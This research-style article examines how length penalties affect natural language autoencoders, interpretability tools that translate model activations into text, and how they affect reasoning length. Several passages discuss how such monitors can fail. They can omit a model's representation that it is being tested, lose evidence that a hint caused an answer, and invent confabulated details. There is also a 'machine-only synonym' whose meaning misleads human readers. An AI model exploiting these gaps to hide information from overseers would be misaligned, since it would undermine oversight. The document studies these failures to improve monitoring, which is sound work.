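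In tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three problems, and performance dropped substantially when the token budget was too small. The models often used many more tokens than the theoretical minimum, so there was room to shorten their reasoning by a constant factor. Some hard problems also need fewer tokens. The number needed to follow a chain of references through a long list, for example, depends on the chain and not on the whole list.

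A length penalty can train a model to guess on long problems instead of working them out. Suppose a correct answer to the cup problem earns 1 point, the length weight λ is 0.001 per token, and the model writes two tokens per swap. Guessing is right one time in five, so working out the answer to a problem with n swaps adds 0.8 points on average, while the penalty subtracts 0.002n. Working it out is therefore worthwhile only for fewer than 400 swaps, and for longer lists the best policy is to guess without writing out any steps.

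Shortening a calculation can also do more damage than shortening a description. A description that is a tenth too short loses its least valuable tenth, but a model that stops tracking the ball with a tenth of the steps left may have almost no information about where it is.

### New words

Better words could restore some of the lost expressiveness. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that models have and people lack. They grant that ordinary language may already be able to describe anything, but reply that the descriptions could be long and cumbersome, as if people had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one. On this view, keeping descriptions short limits what an overseer can learn from a model, even if English itself does not.

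Adding new words barely changes the maximum number of bits a text can carry. Doubling Qwen's vocabulary to 304,000 would raise the limit for 150 tokens from 2,580 bits to 2,730. New words help mainly by letting fluent text use more of the capacity it leaves unused. A word that appears about once in a thousand tokens carries roughly 10 bits, and it might replace a phrase of a dozen words or more. If enough such words raised the average from 3 bits per token to 5, the highest possible FVE in the equal-variance example would rise from 0.16 to 0.25.

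The drawback of new words is that people have to learn them. Hewitt and colleagues stress that having a name for a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and they think a new word works only if the concept is within reach of what its users already know. Their best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts is a 2023 study in which Schut and others extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. But all four had won world championship titles, so the result doesn't show that ordinary overseers could learn such concepts. Bricman's limit to non-specialised vocabulary would rule out new words, at least until they became common.

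A short word can also have a meaning for models that people wouldn't suspect. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes how researchers taught the small model Gemma-3-4B a new word by training only the word's vector on examples of very terse answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack", which they at first took for a mistake. But when they asked for a "lack answer" with a tiramisu recipe, it replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro also became much terser when they used "lack". The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer who read "lack" in an explanation would misunderstand it despite recognising the word.

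## What happens when length is penalised in practice?

In 2026, a researcher tested a length penalty directly by training several natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for the small language model Qwen3-8B. In these runs, the verbalizer, which writes the explanations, earned a reward for accurate reconstruction and lost λ points for every token it wrote:

reward = reconstruction reward − λ × number of tokens

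With a length weight λ of 0.001, a 100-token explanation loses 0.1 points. Every run began from the same warm-started NLA, so the length weight was the only intended difference.

| Length weight λ | Length of explanations, compared with no penalty | Fraction of variance explained (FVE), compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% fewer tokens | 0.007 higher |
| 0.002 | about 40% fewer tokens | 0.015 lower |
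| 0.03 | often a few words, sometimes nothing | below the score before reinforcement learning |

The gain at 0.001 is small enough to be chance. Doubling the length weight to 0.002 removed a further 12% of the original tokens and lowered the FVE by 0.022. The first cuts therefore had little effect on the FVE compared with the next ones, as one would expect if the verbalizer drops its least useful tokens first.

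Training puts little pressure on an ordinary NLA to drop useless tokens. It does not penalise tokens below the cap, and the penalty for drifting from the warm start favours text that looks like the original summaries. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that almost all the explanations its author read from the NLA for Gemma 3 12B had the same three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from it, and a description of the last token. Of the explanations for chats, 80% opened with the word "Structured", which does little to distinguish one chat from another.

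The length experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from terser wording rather than from leaving things out. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a summariser to compress finished explanations to two or three sentences, the FVE fell substantially. A verbalizer trained with a length penalty can learn to keep the words that the reconstructor relies on, but the summariser had no such training. That may explain why shortening explanations through training did so little damage, although the two experiments also used different models.

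The experiment was also limited to one small model and 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and explanations were still getting shorter at the two lower penalty weights when training stopped. The reconstructor stayed fixed during that training by mistake, so it couldn't adapt to shorter text. The researcher later corrected this, repeated two of the runs and got similar results. A larger model may also keep track of more things at once, which would leave less to cut from the explanations.

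### What the shortest explanations keep

At a length weight of 0.03, the explanations often repeated only the last few words of the input, or only the final token. This is an efficient use of a few tokens. In the Gemma explanations, removing the first two parts raised the reconstruction error only a little, while removing the part about the last token raised it much more. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that had read the activations at those 12 positions.

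These words are of little use to an overseer, because anyone can read the end of the input without an NLA. The researcher who ran the length experiment also warned that the information that best reconstructs a vector may not be the information people most need. A model's representation that it is probably being tested might make up only a small part of the activation, so a code that prioritises high-variance features could omit it.

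Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that useful information can disappear even without an explicit length penalty. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with a cap of 150 tokens and tested the explanations throughout training. In one test, the model answered mathematics problems without showing its working, and a judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method. In another, the judge used explanations of book excerpts to estimate when the books were written. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that contribute little to reconstruction may be replaced by details that contribute more.

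Despite this decline, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, and at naming a concept that the researchers had added to its activations. So more training on reconstruction can help or hurt, depending on what the overseer is looking for. A length penalty would presumably increase the competition for space, but the length experiment didn't include tests like these.

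The information lost under a length penalty can be hard to recover by other means. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language, it was usually more accurate with NLA explanations than with the original text. This advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

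Another of their tests was about whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and Bazzani and Mossing thought the activations might contain little information about the hint's effect. Denamganaï (2026) studied a similar question in two other models in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, and found that a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, so in those two models the information was in the activation but was lost in the translation into text.

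### Brevity and truth

A limit on length removes padding well, such as the fixed sentence about Carthage that disappeared early in training. In a second test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the warm-start summaries themselves, which made it harder to cut. For example, it compared the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. Only 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200.

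Removing padding did not make the remaining text true. In the NLA that started from deliberately false summaries, reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%, although its reconstruction became nearly as good as the normal NLA's.

One of the researchers later quickly tested a third kind of text by training an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the input instead of describing it. The verbalizer couldn't recover those tokens from the activation, so it invented passages with roughly the right subject or tone. Given an article about a web developer cheating a television network, it wrote about a woman looking for a trustworthy web developer. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as an ordinary NLA trained for comparison. Ordinary descriptions, false descriptions and invented quotations can therefore all be short and score about equally well.

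A length penalty might even favour false details. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90% of specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the input. Replacing these details with others of the same type, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072. A false name can still carry information if the reconstructor has learned which kinds of text lead to it.

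This seems to conflict with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But they also found that false claims related to the input mattered more than unrelated ones, and that all these trends were noisy. The swapping test also exaggerates the importance of names, because it adds a misleading name as well as removing a useful one.

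If specific names carry the most information per token, a per-token penalty would favour keeping them, true or false, and cutting the vaguer statements around them. The researcher who ran the length experiment hoped that a small penalty would instead reduce spurious claims. Both effects are possible, since some false claims are padding and others help the reconstructor. The experiment measured length and reconstruction but not whether the claims were true, so it can't show which effect is larger.

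Rewarding truth separately works better. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a reward for the share of names, numbers and similar details in an explanation that appeared in the original text. During 800 more training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%. The FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419, so the added reward apparently didn't make reconstruction worse. However, the result comes from one model, and the reward was based only on exact matches. An explanation could name the right person, say something false about them and still earn the reward.

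Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalising false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. One input announced a Korean Language Program event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event, probably at a university, involving Korean language or culture. The second description contains fewer errors mainly because it is less specific.

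The researchers got better results when they waited until the last 50 of 550 training steps, then had a judge reward specific, correct claims as well as penalise false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness, but the explanations became less likely to mention concepts they had added to the activations.

Even a reader who ignores individual errors may learn less than the reconstruction score suggests. Denamganaï gave a language model an NLA explanation and several short accounts of a conversation to rank. One account was true, and the others had one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% is the model's score with shuffled explanations and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Given the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. The explanations were much better for identifying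 which of several unrelated conversations an account described. Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn, because it can't detect consistent swaps like Bricman's red and blue.

### Codes that networks invent

Denamganaï treats an NLA as a game from emergent communication, a field that studies the codes neural networks develop when they have to cooperate. The field's experiments are much simpler than NLAs, but they let researchers compare a learned code with the shortest one possible.

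In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker network to tell a listener network which of 1,000 inputs the speaker had received. Some inputs were far more common than others, as some words are in a language. In one version, the speaker had 40 symbols, including one that ended the message, and each message could be up to 30 symbols long. The best code would have needed at most three symbols per message, because two symbols followed by the end marker give 39 × 39 = 1,521 possible messages, more than enough for 1,000 inputs.

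The networks instead used messages close to the 30-symbol limit and gave the most common inputs the longest ones, whereas human languages give common words short forms. Chaabouni and colleagues traced the difference to the listener. Even before training, the long messages produced more distinct internal states in the listener than shorter codes did, which made them easier to tell apart. The speaker was not initially biased towards long messages, but length carried no penalty, so it could learn to send the messages that the listener distinguished most easily.

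Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty for each symbol. The most common input now got the shortest message, and message length increased across the 40 most common inputs. The rest got messages that were similar to one another in length and much shorter than before. The code was still less efficient than a human language. Training also took longer, and fewer runs reached the required 99% accuracy. Even fewer succeeded as the researchers raised the penalty.

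Those failures happened because the length penalty made a good code harder to find, not because there were too few possible messages, since three symbols are enough and the speaker could still use 30. Even without the penalty, the networks needed many more possible messages than inputs before they learned reliably. Counting the messages a short code allows therefore underestimates how much a length penalty can hinder training. The reported message lengths also leave out this effect, because they come only from successful runs.

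Pressure towards short messages can also improve a code's structure. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained a sender to describe pictures and a receiver to rebuild them. One set of pictures varied in six properties, such as floor colour and object shape, giving 480,000 combinations. Learning a separate symbol for every combination would be impractical, but a compositional code, which has reusable parts for the separate properties, could describe a red cube on a green floor even if that combination had never appeared in training.

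Elberg and colleagues had the receiver guess the picture after every symbol instead of penalising length directly. Every guess counted towards the loss, so the sender could reduce the loss by putting useful information early. This cut the number of symbols needed for a good reconstruction by 24% and slightly improved the final reconstructions. They also trained each new sender to reproduce only the receiver's final picture, not the previous sender's exact message. This made the code more compositional and barely reduced accuracy.

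Elberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which too much pressure to compress produced ambiguous codes, while pressure only to be expressive produced unstructured codes that are hard to learn. In their own results, giving more weight to the later guesses improved reconstruction but could make the code less systematic.

People discussing the NLA length experiment proposed a similar scheme. The verbalizer would describe the most important things first and add finer details later, and training would score the text at several points so that a reader could stop at any of them. One participant worried about fixing those points in advance. Some activations need more words than others, and a verbalizer that had to describe each one in exactly 16 tokens might write contorted phrases. A penalty per token avoids this problem because the verbalizer can use more tokens when they help enough to justify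 the penalty.

The networks in both the signalling game and the picture game invented their own symbols. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary language instead. A language model writes a rule that describes what an agent did when it earned high rewards, the agent learns a new policy guided by that rule, and the cycle repeats. Across five tasks, including a maze and planning how a robot should grasp objects, agents trained this way generalised better than those trained by standard methods. In three further studies, the rules also helped people do the tasks better.

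Examples in the 2024 version of *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* illustrate how a rule can improve as it gets simpler. In a two-player game, the second rule listed an action for each of five observations, with the same action for two of them. The fifth rule replaced the list with a single instruction to match the other player's observation-based choice for all five.

These agents also have an advantage over a model whose internal state must pass entirely through text. The rule guides learning but doesn't replace the policy, so the method still works when the rule describes only part of the best policy. A robot can learn from a sentence where to hold a cup, then work out the exact angle of its fingers by practice. The comparison was with agents that had no rules, not longer ones, so it supports using language more than keeping it brief.

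### Accuracy and the length of reasoning

Developers have much more experience with limiting the length of the reasoning that models write before answering, mostly to save computing time. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers and for keeping to a length given in the prompt. On a wide range of tasks, the accuracy of the trained model, also called L1, fell gradually as the requested length got shorter. A version with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o when both wrote the same amount of reasoning.

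Other developers soon adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The reward encouraged the model to match the budget exactly for about 300 steps, then to stay within it and use fewer tokens where it could for about 100 more.

Average accuracy can change gradually with a length limit even when the model fails abruptly on individual problems. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) assumes that each problem has a token complexity, a minimum number of tokens that a given model needs to solve it. Suppose ten problems need 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 tokens. With a cap of 500 tokens, the model solves five of them, and it solves one more for each 100 tokens added to the cap. Overall accuracy rises steadily, but the model fails any problem whose minimum is even slightly above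 the cap.

In the same example, using one cap for every problem is wasteful. Solving all ten with equal budgets takes 1,000 tokens each, while giving each problem only what it needs takes 550 on average. The paper uses the average number of tokens needed per problem to estimate how far reasoning could shrink without losing accuracy. Asking models to be concise cut their tokens by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at similar accuracy, but the best possible allocation would cut them by a factor of 3.2 to 11.2.

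That lower limit is hard to reach because doing so requires knowing how many tokens a problem needs before solving it. The limit also depends on the model. Average token complexity was 42.4 for a Claude Haiku model and 17.9 for a Claude Sonnet model with similar accuracy, so a cap of 30 tokens per problem would be below the first model's average and well above the second's.
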